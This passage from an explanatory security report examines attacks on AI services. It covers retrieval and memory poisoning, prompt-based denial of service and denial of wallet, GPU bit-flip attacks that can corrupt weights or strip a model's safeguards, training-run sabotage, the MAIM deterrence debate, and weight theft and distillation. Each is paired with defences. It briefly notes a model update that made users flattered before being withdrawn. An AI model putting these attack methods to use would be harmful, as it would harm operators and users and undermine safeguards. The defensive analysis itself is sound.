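Collapse can happen even when everyone publishes and trains in good faith. Causing it deliberately in a leading model would be very hard, because the attacker would need enough text to outweigh the genuine text developers already hold, and would have to get it past their filters. Pravda's 40,000 archived pages amount to about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion in a single monthly crawl. A language with little text online would be easier to flood, but an attacker with that much influence would probably rather spread a particular claim than degrade a model.

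A small service that trains on its own answers is more at risk. The ministry's contractor fine-tunes the model on answers the model gave earlier, so questions about rare kinds of grant could drop out of the training data within a few rounds. The contractor can prevent this by keeping the original examples and adding answers written by officials.

### Keeping the store clean

The most direct defence is to control who can write to the store. If the ministry lets the assistant read only the current applicant's file and guidance that officials publish, a letter announcing a new deadline can mislead it only about that applicant's case. This doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over an official's account, so the index should also record who added each document and when.

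Operators of chatbots that search the open web can't restrict who writes there, but they can choose which sources to trust. DFRLab points out that they can block a known propaganda site at retrieval without changing the model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda's domains from a European model's training data. But a list of domains misses copies on other sites. The Demos study found the foundation's material at 437 different links, spread over sites that made one source look like many.

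Reputation-based ranking has a similar weakness. ISD found about 900 sites outside the Pravda network that had linked to its articles, and more than 80% of the English-language sites it reviewed treated the articles as credible. Search engines count a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page disputes the article.

Software can also check retrieved passages before the model uses them. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question and flagging text with unusually high perplexity, but neither stopped their attack. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues had more success in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) with a filter that looks for properties separating planted texts from genuine ones. With the filter, a system under attack performed nearly as well as one under no attack. However, they designed the filter against *PoisonedRAG*,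 and defences against prompt injection have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

Answers that show their sources let a reader catch what the software missed, provided the sources support the answer. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the pages cited. In NPR's own test, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The help desk could do better by quoting the relevant sentence of the guidance word for word, so that ordinary software can check the quote against the original.

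The equivalent precautions for an agent's memory are to give entries an expiry date and to review those that affect more than one user. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested trust scores that fall as an entry ages. The threshold was hard to set because a strict one rejected nearly everything and a lax one let subtle attacks through. Expiry also deletes useful memories, so it suits a record of last month's answers better than a record of an applicant's stated disability.

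An operator that finds a false entry needs a clean copy to restore. Regular copies of the index and the memory provide one only if they go back to before the attack. The UNC6508 hackers stayed in a hospital network for more than a year, and an operator that kept copies for only 30 days would have had no clean one left by then. Restoring a copy also loses every genuine change made since, unless the record of who wrote what lets the operator remove only the attacker's entries. Undoing a model's retraining on ratings likewise requires an earlier version. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users within days because it still had the previous version.

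## How is an AI service overloaded or made too costly to run?

An attacker can overload an AI service, or run up its bill, by sending valid requests that take far more work than usual to answer. In a test on a small server, researchers spent less than a dollar to make users wait hundreds of times longer than normal. The best-known attack on a live AI service, against DeepSeek in January 2025, seems to have used older methods that flood a site with traffic.

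### Why one request can cost thousands of times more than another

According to *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a server processes the whole prompt in one pass through the model, then makes another pass for each token of the reply, so a 30,000-token reply takes about 30,000 passes. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. The user may never see those tokens, but providers generally charge for them as output, so even a one-line answer can be expensive.

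A long reply also takes up memory. For every token in the context, the server stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them at each pass. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give its size as

2 × *L* × *n* × *h* × *d* × *b*,

where *L* is the number of tokens, *n* the number of layers in the model, *h* the number of stored "heads" in each layer, *d* the number of values per head and *b* the bytes per value. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, this comes to about 147 kilobytes per token. A 500-token reply therefore needs 74 megabytes and a 30,000-token reply needs 4.4 gigabytes. The graphics card in their main tests had roughly 26 gigabytes left after loading this model, enough for about 360 of the short replies or six of the long ones.

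The long reply also holds its memory for longer. A reply 60 times as long needs on average 60 times the memory, for 60 times as many passes, so it makes 3,600 times the demand on memory. Prompts take up memory too, so with a 2,000-token prompt the ratio falls to about 450.

Agents can multiply the cost further because they usually reprocess their whole context at each step. If each of *n* steps adds *t* tokens, the agent processes *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens in total. At 1,000 added tokens per step, an agent processes 5.05 million tokens over a hundred steps. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which reuses input the model has already processed, but cached tokens are seldom free. An agent that can start other agents is riskier still, because if each one starts two more, there are 1,023 agents after ten generations, counting the first agent as one generation.

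### What a 30,000-token reply would cost the help desk

Suppose the ministry's help desk normally answers in 500 tokens, and an attacker finds a question that makes it write 30,000. Griffith, in *From bean counters to token counters*, gives a price of $10–50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and about $0.30 for a cheap model. He does not separate input from output, but output usually costs more, so $50 is the more likely price for a reply. The table leaves out the cost of the prompt.

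| Price per million output tokens | 1,000 replies of 500 tokens | 1,000 replies of 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25 | $1,500 |
| $10 | $5 | $300 |
| $0.30 | $0.15 | $9 |

A help desk that answers 300 questions a day with the $50 model spends $7.50 a day on replies. An attacker who sends ten of the expensive questions a minute adds $900 an hour, or $21,600 a day. Choosing a cheaper model helps a great deal, since a thousand of the expensive questions sent to the $0.30 model cost less than a thousand ordinary replies from the $50 model.

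The same attack also uses up capacity. One attack for every 60 ordinary questions would take up half of the service's output. If the ministry ran its own server that produced 2,000 tokens a second, it could give four ordinary replies a second. Ten attacks a minute would need 5,000 tokens a second, so a queue would build up even if no applicant asked anything.

### From sponge examples to endless reasoning

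In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. These inputs increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200 on the image and language models the team tested. According to Li and colleagues, part of the method relied on a design common in translation models and doesn't work on the kind of model behind most chatbots.

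*ThinkTrap* is aimed at those chatbots. The attacker only needs to send prompts and see how long the replies are, which any customer can do. An automated search uses the reply lengths to find short prompts that make the model write at length. Li and colleagues tried this on eight models in mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with prompts of 20 tokens and replies capped at 4,096. On four of the models, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt that reached the cap. This cost about 10 cents for Gemini and 2 cents for DeepSeek R1. The other models took up to 100,000 tokens.

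The researchers measured slowdowns on private servers and did not try to slow down any commercial service. Response times rose by a factor of up to 100, and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. In one test, they sent ten prompts a minute to a small model running on four old consumer graphics cards. After about 80 prompts, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed.

That test is weak evidence about a commercial service. The server still slowed down badly when Li and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens. At ten requests a minute, it had to produce only about 43 tokens a second, so ten honest users a minute would probably have overloaded it too. A test with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight data-centre processors is more convincing. That service collapsed after dozens of prompts, even with a detector that stopped repetitive replies.

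The prompts also transferred poorly to unrelated models. Those that Li and colleagues found for one DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on such models, though they often worked on other models trained on the same DeepSeek examples. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess which model the ministry uses.

### Attacks on the server's queue and memory

In February 2026 Wang and colleagues argued that making a model write at length does little harm to other users of a modern server. Older servers processed requests in fixed batches, and every request in a batch waited for the longest one to finish. Modern servers use continuous batching, which updates the batch after every token, so a waiting request can immediately take the place of one that has finished. If the server has 16 places, an endless reply occupies one of them and the other 15 continue to serve other requests.

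They tested this with Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used inference server. Even when 50–75% of requests were attacks, ordinary users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly. But the argument depends on the server having spare memory, and once long replies fill the KV cache, there is no room left for anyone's requests.

The Fill and Squeeze attack exploits the server's limited memory. Long replies first fill it, so the next request in the queue doesn't fit. By default, vLLM serves requests in order, so smaller requests behind that one wait too. The attacker then sends just enough extra work to keep memory full. This forces the server to evict partly answered requests and later recalculate everything it had stored for them. For long contexts, the recalculation takes time roughly proportional to the square of their length.

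The attacker in this study is a paying customer who cannot see inside the server. After calibrating on a similar server of their own, the attacker can infer how full the memory is from how fast tokens arrive. The table shows how long ordinary users waited for their first token on a single graphics card. Both attacks prolonged the model's reasoning in the same way, but only Fill and Squeeze adjusted its requests to the state of the server's memory.

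| Model | No attack | Long reasoning alone | Fill and Squeeze | Attacker's cost, alone and with Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 35.95 s | $0.92; $0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 104.50 s | $0.68; $0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 16.08 s | $0.85; $0.86 |

The results support the claim that targeting memory does more harm, but not the claim that attacks on the model alone are harmless. Even without Fill and Squeeze, such attacks made users of the Gemma and DeepSeek models wait more than ten seconds. On SGLang, another inference server, one of the older attacks made Gemma's users wait 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves memory for replies in advance, so ordinary flooding fills that memory sooner.

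The attack stopped working when Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight graphics cards and kept the attack at the same strength. It also failed against a Llama 3.1 model with a context limit of 8,192 tokens. But when they replayed a record of real traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times, when honest users had already filled much of the memory. They did not attack a live service, but they watched traffic on an industry partner's servers and confirmed that token timing still revealed memory use there, though less accurately than in the laboratory.

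### The attack on DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that it was limiting new registrations because of large-scale malicious attacks. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so a rush of genuine users was probably straining the service too. DeepSeek did not say how much of the disruption each caused.

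The most detailed account comes from XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QAX. XLab reported that the attackers first bounced traffic off other people's servers, then sent floods of web requests, and on 30 January added two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) called HailBot and RapperBot. CISA (2024) and its partners sort these familiar kinds of attack into volumetric attacks, which use up bandwidth, protocol attacks, which exploit weaknesses in network protocols, and application attacks, which target a particular service. XLab's account describes a shift from volumetric to application attacks, but doesn't mention prompts designed to make the model write at length.

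Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Chinese state media stressed that attacking addresses were in the United States, but a hijacked device's address shows only where the device is. Botnet operators also rent out their networks, so identifying the operator might not reveal who ordered the attack. The case shows that an organised attack on an AI service can last for days, but it is not evidence that a state was involved.

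An operator can often filter a flood like this before it reaches the model, using the same commercial services that protect other websites. Those services help less when an attacker sends only ten valid questions a minute.

### Denial of tokens and denial of wallet

In October 2026 the national cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. ExecutiveGov reports that the document distinguishes two attacks. Denial of tokens locks out legitimate users by using up an organisation's supply of tokens or triggering its rate limits, often through automated prompts or misuse of a public AI tool. Denial of wallet targets the organisation's budget with complex queries or loops that make a model repeatedly process its own output. An attacker with stolen keys can do either without using the public chat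 page.

The agencies recommend sorting uses of AI into three tiers:

- Cyber defence and incident response come first, with capacity reserved for them.
- Core business functions, such as compliance and policy analysis, form a middle tier that the organisation monitors.
- Routine productivity tasks, such as drafting email, come last, and the organisation can slow them down when demand peaks.

The order makes sense for an organisation under attack, because its defenders may need AI most when someone is trying to exhaust the supply. It is less helpful for a public service such as the ministry's help desk, which is probably a core function but is also the part of the ministry's AI that strangers can reach most easily. If the help desk shares a token allowance with the security team, an attacker can use the chat page to consume tokens the team needs to investigate the attack. The ministry should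 therefore give the help desk a separate allowance.

The guidance also covers shortages that no attacker caused. gHale's *How to Manage SI Tokens* (2026) lists outages and periods of high demand among the events that operators of critical infrastructure should prepare for ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new name for AI). Legitimate use can also exhaust a budget. Global News cites a Bloomberg report that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and then capped employees' use. ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks* describes agents that employees build and forget about, which keep running at the company's expense.

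### Which defences work, and what do they cost honest users?

Most defences ration some resource, so they also affect people with a good reason to use a lot of it. At the help desk, these might include an applicant with a complicated case or an adviser asking on behalf of dozens of people.

| Defence | What it does | What gets past it | Cost to honest heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on reply length, reasoning or agent steps | Caps the cost of any one request | Many requests just under the limit | Long answers stop early |
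| Quota per identity | Stops one account from using up the service | An attacker with many accounts | They run out and have to wait |
| Spending alarm | Shortens an attack by alerting staff | Whatever the attacker spends before staff react | None, unless the alarm also cuts off access |
| Reserved capacity | Keeps essential work running | An attack through the essential service itself | Lower-priority work slows down |
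| Second provider | Keeps the service running if one provider fails | Attacks on the budget | Answers may change in style or quality |
| Manual fallback | Handles urgent cases without AI | A long outage that exhausts staff | Slow answers |

Hard limits on reply length are the obvious first step for the help desk, because few questions about grants need a long answer. A limit of 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, would cut the cost of the worst reply from $1.50 to 5 cents. Li and colleagues doubt such limits because only a 128-token cap protected their small server, but that server could barely handle ordinary use. The failed attack on Llama 3.1 is better evidence, and it suggests that a limit can work on modern software. Limits suit research assistants and coding agents much less well, because their users often want long output.

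A limit on total spending is riskier. If the ministry stops the service for the day once it has spent $75, an attacker can no longer run up a huge bill (denial of wallet) but can shut down the help desk every morning (denial of tokens) by using up $75 of the ministry's money.

Quotas per identity reduce this problem. With replies capped at 5 cents, $75 pays for 1,500 replies. If each applicant can ask 20 questions a day, an attacker needs 75 accounts to use them all in a day. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can get around per-account limits by using many accounts, so the quota should apply to a verified person or organisation wherever possible. That is easier for a ministry that already checks applicants' identities than for a chatbot open to anyone. A state could still obtain 75 stolen identities, and the adviser with dozens of clients would need an exemption.

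Changes to the queue can protect a server without refusing anyone. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gave each request a fixed number of tokens per turn, such as 1,024, then sent it to the back of the queue. It kept the service running against a single attacker, although legitimate requests for long answers took noticeably more time. Several attackers at once could still cause long delays. Wang and colleagues suggest letting small requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit in memory. This removes most of the delay before the first token, but replies would still arrive slowly while memory was full. Only the operator of the inference server can make these changes, so a ministry that rents its model has to ask the provider about them.

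Filters try to detect prompts that take a lot of computation to answer before the model answers them. A filter that looks for improbable text catches gibberish but misses attacks written as fluent questions. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares such a filter with its own on four kinds of attack, using the F1 score, which falls when a filter misses attacks or blocks legitimate requests. On fluent attack prompts, the simple filter scored 36.5 out of 100 and SHIELD scored 100. On the other three kinds, SHIELD scored between 95 and 100.

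SHIELD compares each prompt with known attacks, searches it for known fragments and then has a language model judge it. Legitimate prompts have to pass all three checks, which take almost 1.8 seconds in total, so honest users bear most of the delay. Sivaroopan and colleagues keep the first check lenient because a stricter setting would block more legitimate prompts that resemble attacks.

Spending alarms don't burden users, but they need more detail than a typical bill provides. According to the FinOps Foundation, which promotes better management of technology spending, a model provider's invoice breaks down usage by key, project or workspace at most. In its September 2026 survey, 23% of respondents wanted more transparency and detail from providers, while 4% asked for lower prices. If the help desk has its own key, a sudden rise in that key's usage can be traced to it. If an attack costs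 $900 an hour, checking hourly instead of daily would catch it before it added about another $20,000. Alarms can also reveal other problems. The five agencies note that a spike in tokens may mean someone is extracting data, and it could also come from mass querying to copy the model.

Cutting token use too far can weaken security. Tracey Hannan-Jones, a security consultant, told ITPro that shortening prompts may remove security instructions and rules for handling data. Employees facing tight limits may also turn to AI tools that their employer hasn't approved.

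Reserved capacity and a second provider both cost money even when they aren't needed. The agencies accept the cost of reserved capacity in return for continuity. A second provider would have helped businesses that relied on DeepSeek in January 2025. It would also give some protection against *ThinkTrap*, whose prompts rarely worked on unrelated models. But if the ministry's software automatically sends overflow to the second provider with no spending limit, an attacker can run up charges with both providers.

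The ministry has to plan staff time as well as tokens if it wants a manual fallback. If each of the help desk's 300 daily questions took an official five minutes, answering them all would take 25 hours a day, or three to four people working full time. A ministry that had already moved those people to other work could answer only the most urgent questions, such as those from applicants about to lose their homes, and would need a way to identify those questions without the assistant.

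## Could a state sabotage the chips or the training run itself?

A state with access to the computers that train a model could probably spoil the training, and the developer might mistake the damage for an accident. No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has done this. Researchers have shown that an attacker who shares a graphics card with a victim can ruin a finished model by changing a single bit of its weights. So far nobody has carried out this attack on the type of card that leading developers use for training.

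### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument that states will try such sabotage comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predict a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. The argument has four main premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could let a state that alone controlled it develop weapons fast enough to dominate every rival.
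2. The state might instead lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
3. Rivals' survival is therefore at risk whether the project succeeds or goes wrong, so they will not wait to find out.
4. Sabotaging such a project is much easier than protecting it.

If all four hold, a state that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has little reason to make one. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

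Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. Even if 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year.

They also propose a ladder of actions, which rivals should discuss in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. The last column is inferred from the kind of action.

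| Rung | Examples | Would the victim know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages; hacking employees' phones | Perhaps never |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run; making processors fail more often; stealing weights | Perhaps, but it could look like bad luck |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code; disrupting a data centre's cooling or power | Yes |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power station | Yes |
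| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

### Can the threat work?

MAIM requires each state to know how far its rivals have progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that they often can't. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A state might miss a breakthrough altogether, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

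In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't solve the problem for MAIM, which depends on seeing what the other side is doing. They have a better answer to David Abecassis, who warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They write that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act.

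Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough lasting damage to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state may as well carry on. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, questions whether sabotage can stop progress at all. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, and other states would learn its intentions from how it responded. This is a more modest claim than the original, although they also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences.

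The third dispute is about escalation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger and think inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. But a rival has much more reason to test a vague limit on AI, because giving up an AI project could mean losing the race, while it loses little by leaving the grid alone.

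In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute the first premise. They doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Nobody has run a recursion to its end, so there is no direct evidence for either view. The fourth premise, that sabotage is easy, is more testable.

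### How one bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*. The size of an ordinary weight is

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

A weight of 0.01 has an exponent of 8. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 adds 16, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, and turns 0.01 into about 655. That one weight can then swamp everything else the model calculates. Changing the lowest bit of the fraction would alter the weight by less than 0.1%.

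An attacker can flip bits without permission to write to them. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of tiny cells, and reading one row very rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it. Security researchers have studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on the separate graphics cards that run most AI models.

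The researchers used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory that cloud companies also rent out. They could flip eight bits in the parts of the memory they tested. The attacker needed no administrator's rights but had to run code on the same card as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card. The attacker also had to get the victim's weights stored over a vulnerable bit, and error correction had to be off.

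Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tried four of the flips on each of five image-recognition models, which on average identified 71.3% of test pictures correctly before the attack. Two of the flips hit an exponent's top bit and reduced average accuracy to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits and left accuracy almost unchanged. These are the worst results from 50 attempts with each flip, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

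If this happened to the ministry's help desk, it would probably start producing nonsense, and reloading the weights would fix it. A less obvious change could do more harm. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which at most 25 chosen bit flips removed language models' safeguards. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines flips in KV-cache blocks that a server reuses between requests. These would affect only the requests that share the damaged block, so most users would see nothing wrong.

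### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with each block of data. The version on the A6000 can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that it would stop their attack, but would use about 6.5% of the card's memory and slow AI tasks by 3–10%. Some operators leave it off for speed, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

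The *GPUBreach* attack also needs error correction to be off, but it uses a flip to corrupt the table that controls which program may use which part of the card's memory, rather than a weight. This gives the attacker access to all of the card's memory, including other users' data. The researchers used this access to change one instruction in a mathematics library that many models rely on, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. *JITterFlip* (2026) also targets the software that runs a language model, using a single flipped bit.

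In August 2026, *GPUThor* showed that error correction does not always protect graphics cards from bit flips. The attack produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as earlier attacks on graphics cards, enough for several to land in the same block of memory. On an A6000 with error correction on, it caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each one stopped the card until someone reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. Three flips in one block can go undetected, and the researchers used such an error to take full control of the host computer. They took about four days to find suitable bits.

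The attack still has limits that matter for training. *GPUThor* reports flips on four related workstation cards but none on the other cards tested, which included several newer ones and the A30. The A30 uses high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type found in the processors that train leading models. *GPUHammer* had also failed on the A100, which uses the same type of memory. This memory may not be immune, since researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in an older version of it. But a large training cluster usually works for one developer, so an outsider has no way to run code next to the target. A spy already inside could change the software instead of flipping bits. Bit-flipping is therefore mainly a threat to models running on cheap shared cards, such as one a ministry might rent.

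### How a training run could go wrong quietly

In a large training run, thousands of processors each work out how the weights should change to fit their share of the text. The cluster averages these changes, called gradients, and updates every copy of the model. A huge error usually causes a jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, but a small error may not show up at all.

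Training can also absorb many small errors. If one of 10,000 processors is slightly wrong, averaging shrinks its error 10,000-fold, and the correct gradients keep pulling the weights back. A saboteur would do better to alter software that every processor runs, so that all the errors push in the same direction. The options Hendrycks and colleagues list include corrupting gradients and tampering with the software that handles faulty processors. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by a US Army Reserve officer, suggests feeding false readings to the program that assigns work, so that it overloads processors that are already hot, causing failures that would look like an engineering problem.

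The developer might keep restarting the run while engineers looked for a bug. If 100,000 processors cost $2 an hour each, a month of wasted work costs $144 million. Or the run might finish normally but produce a mediocre model. Nobody knows exactly how good a new model should be, so the developer could blame the data or the design.

Accidental faults suggest how hard sabotage would be to find. A processor can give a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Meta described files that kept disappearing from one of its systems. Its engineers eventually traced the losses to one core of one processor, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156 but got other powers of 1.1 right.

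Such faults also occur in AI training. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That figure excludes any corruption that nobody noticed.

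In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn as faulty. Most of the errors were small, but models trained on the faulty machines could end up with different weights, and in some cases the loss jumped. The study shows that hardware faults can change a model without stopping the run. It is weaker evidence that such faults make a model worse. The faults were also random, whereas a saboteur would choose the most damaging ones.

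### Stuxnet, fast16 and an intern

States have sabotaged technical projects in this way before. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The centrifuges wore out or broke, and for a long time the cause looked like poor engineering. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility.

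An older piece of malware, fast16, is closer to the sabotage of a training run because it attacked calculations. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm SentinelOne found hackers had used it in 2005 to tamper with high-precision calculation software. According to a news report quoted in *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026), it spread across networks by itself and silently altered the results of physical simulations, which could ruin research or damage real equipment.

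Schneier writes that fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its operators used it against Iran. Evidence for an American origin includes a reference to fast16 in leaked US National Security Agency hacking tools. The link to Iran is less certain. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026), a technical analysis, calls it plausible that Iran relied on the kind of simulation software that fast16 targeted.

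Sabotage is easier to hide in a training run than in these targets. An engineer can look up the right speed for a centrifuge or test a simulated part in a laboratory, but nobody can look up what a new model's weights should be. The damage is easier to undo, though, because a developer can restart training from a saved copy, while a broken centrifuge has to be replaced. Unlike the equipment Stuxnet attacked, which stayed the same for years, training software changes constantly, and developers test the model as it trains, so a hidden change would have to survive many updates and inspections.

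The one confirmed case of someone sabotaging AI training involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's models. It called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The case shows that one person with ordinary access can disrupt training, but it provides little evidence about whether a state could do so for months without anyone noticing.

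### Checking the weights and the arithmetic

An operator can detect altered weights with a checksum, a fingerprint like those used to identify software components. The ministry or its provider should compare the developer's checksum with the weights both on disk and in the graphics card's memory, because Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory. It should also check the software that runs the model, because *GPUBreach* did not change the weights. An attacker who controls the machine could fake the result of either check, so it also helps to ask the model a fixed set of questions from another computer and compare the answers with earlier ones.

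Checksums are less useful during training because the weights are supposed to change at every step. Copies of the model on different machines should still match after each update, so a mismatch reveals a faulty machine. But if the error got into the average used for the update, every copy will be wrong in the same way.

Repeating some of the work on different machines can catch corrupted training steps. If a developer rechecks a random 1% of steps, the chance of catching at least one of *n* corrupted steps is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 95% when *n* is 300. Rechecking adds about 1% to the computing. Google used this kind of repetition to find faulty hardware while training Gemini. It works only if healthy machines give identical results, which takes effort because large training runs normally vary slightly. The second machine also needs an independently built copy of the software, because malware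 that spreads across a network, as fast16 did, could make both machines give the same wrong answer.

Checkpoints, which are regularly saved copies of the weights and training state, limit what an attack can destroy. Once engineers find the fault, they can return to the last checkpoint saved before it began. This works only if that checkpoint still exists, so the developer should keep some older ones where the people and programs running the training cannot change them.

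After *GPUThor*, NVIDIA advised operators to leave error correction on without relying on it alone, restrict the card's access to the host computer's memory, watch for unusual memory errors and choose data-centre cards where security matters most, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a US network that pools computing for research. Small Wars Journal also recommends checking firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip, and recording everyone who has handled a model's weights. These measures protect against tampering after manufacture, but they protect less well if someone has altered the chip's design or compromised its factory, which Hendrycks and colleagues list as possible forms of sabotage.

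Insiders can get around many of these defences because they need access to do their jobs. A developer can give staff only the access they need and require a second person to approve changes to the training code. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend vetting and programmes to detect insider threats, noting that a foreign government could pressure a researcher who visits home. But they oppose removing foreign researchers en masse, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. They consider it implausible that a company could keep out a superpower without crippling its own work.

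Under MAIM, too much protection would be dangerous because states must remain able to stop each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses what would happen if leading projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage. States could then deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A developer that adopts the defences above protects itself from criminals and disgruntled insiders, but it also removes some of a rival government's covert alternatives to a missile strike.

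## How are a model's abilities and weights stolen?

A thief can imitate a rival's model by training another model on its answers, which researchers call distillation, or can copy the file of weights from the developer's computers. The US government accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. No state is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading model, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly could not count on stopping a determined attempt.

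### What each kind of theft gives the thief

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model with all its abilities. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that the thief avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to customers. The thief still needs enough processors to run it. The weights also don't include the methods that produced them, so they are less useful for building the next model.

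A distilled model only imitates the original. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that such copies do not reach the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he also argued that they can appear to match those models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic reports that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy. Its own research found that distilling a leading model could pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects.

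An attacker can also practise on either copy without being seen, whereas practising a prompt injection on a rented model leaves records that the developer can search, and the attacker may lose the account. With the weights, the attacker can also calculate which changes to a text make the wanted response more likely, instead of guessing. The practice is incomplete if the service also relies on classifiers that the attacker doesn't have.

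A distilled copy is a less exact substitute for the original model, but it may still be useful, since *ThinkTrap* prompts that worked against one model often worked against others trained on the same DeepSeek examples.

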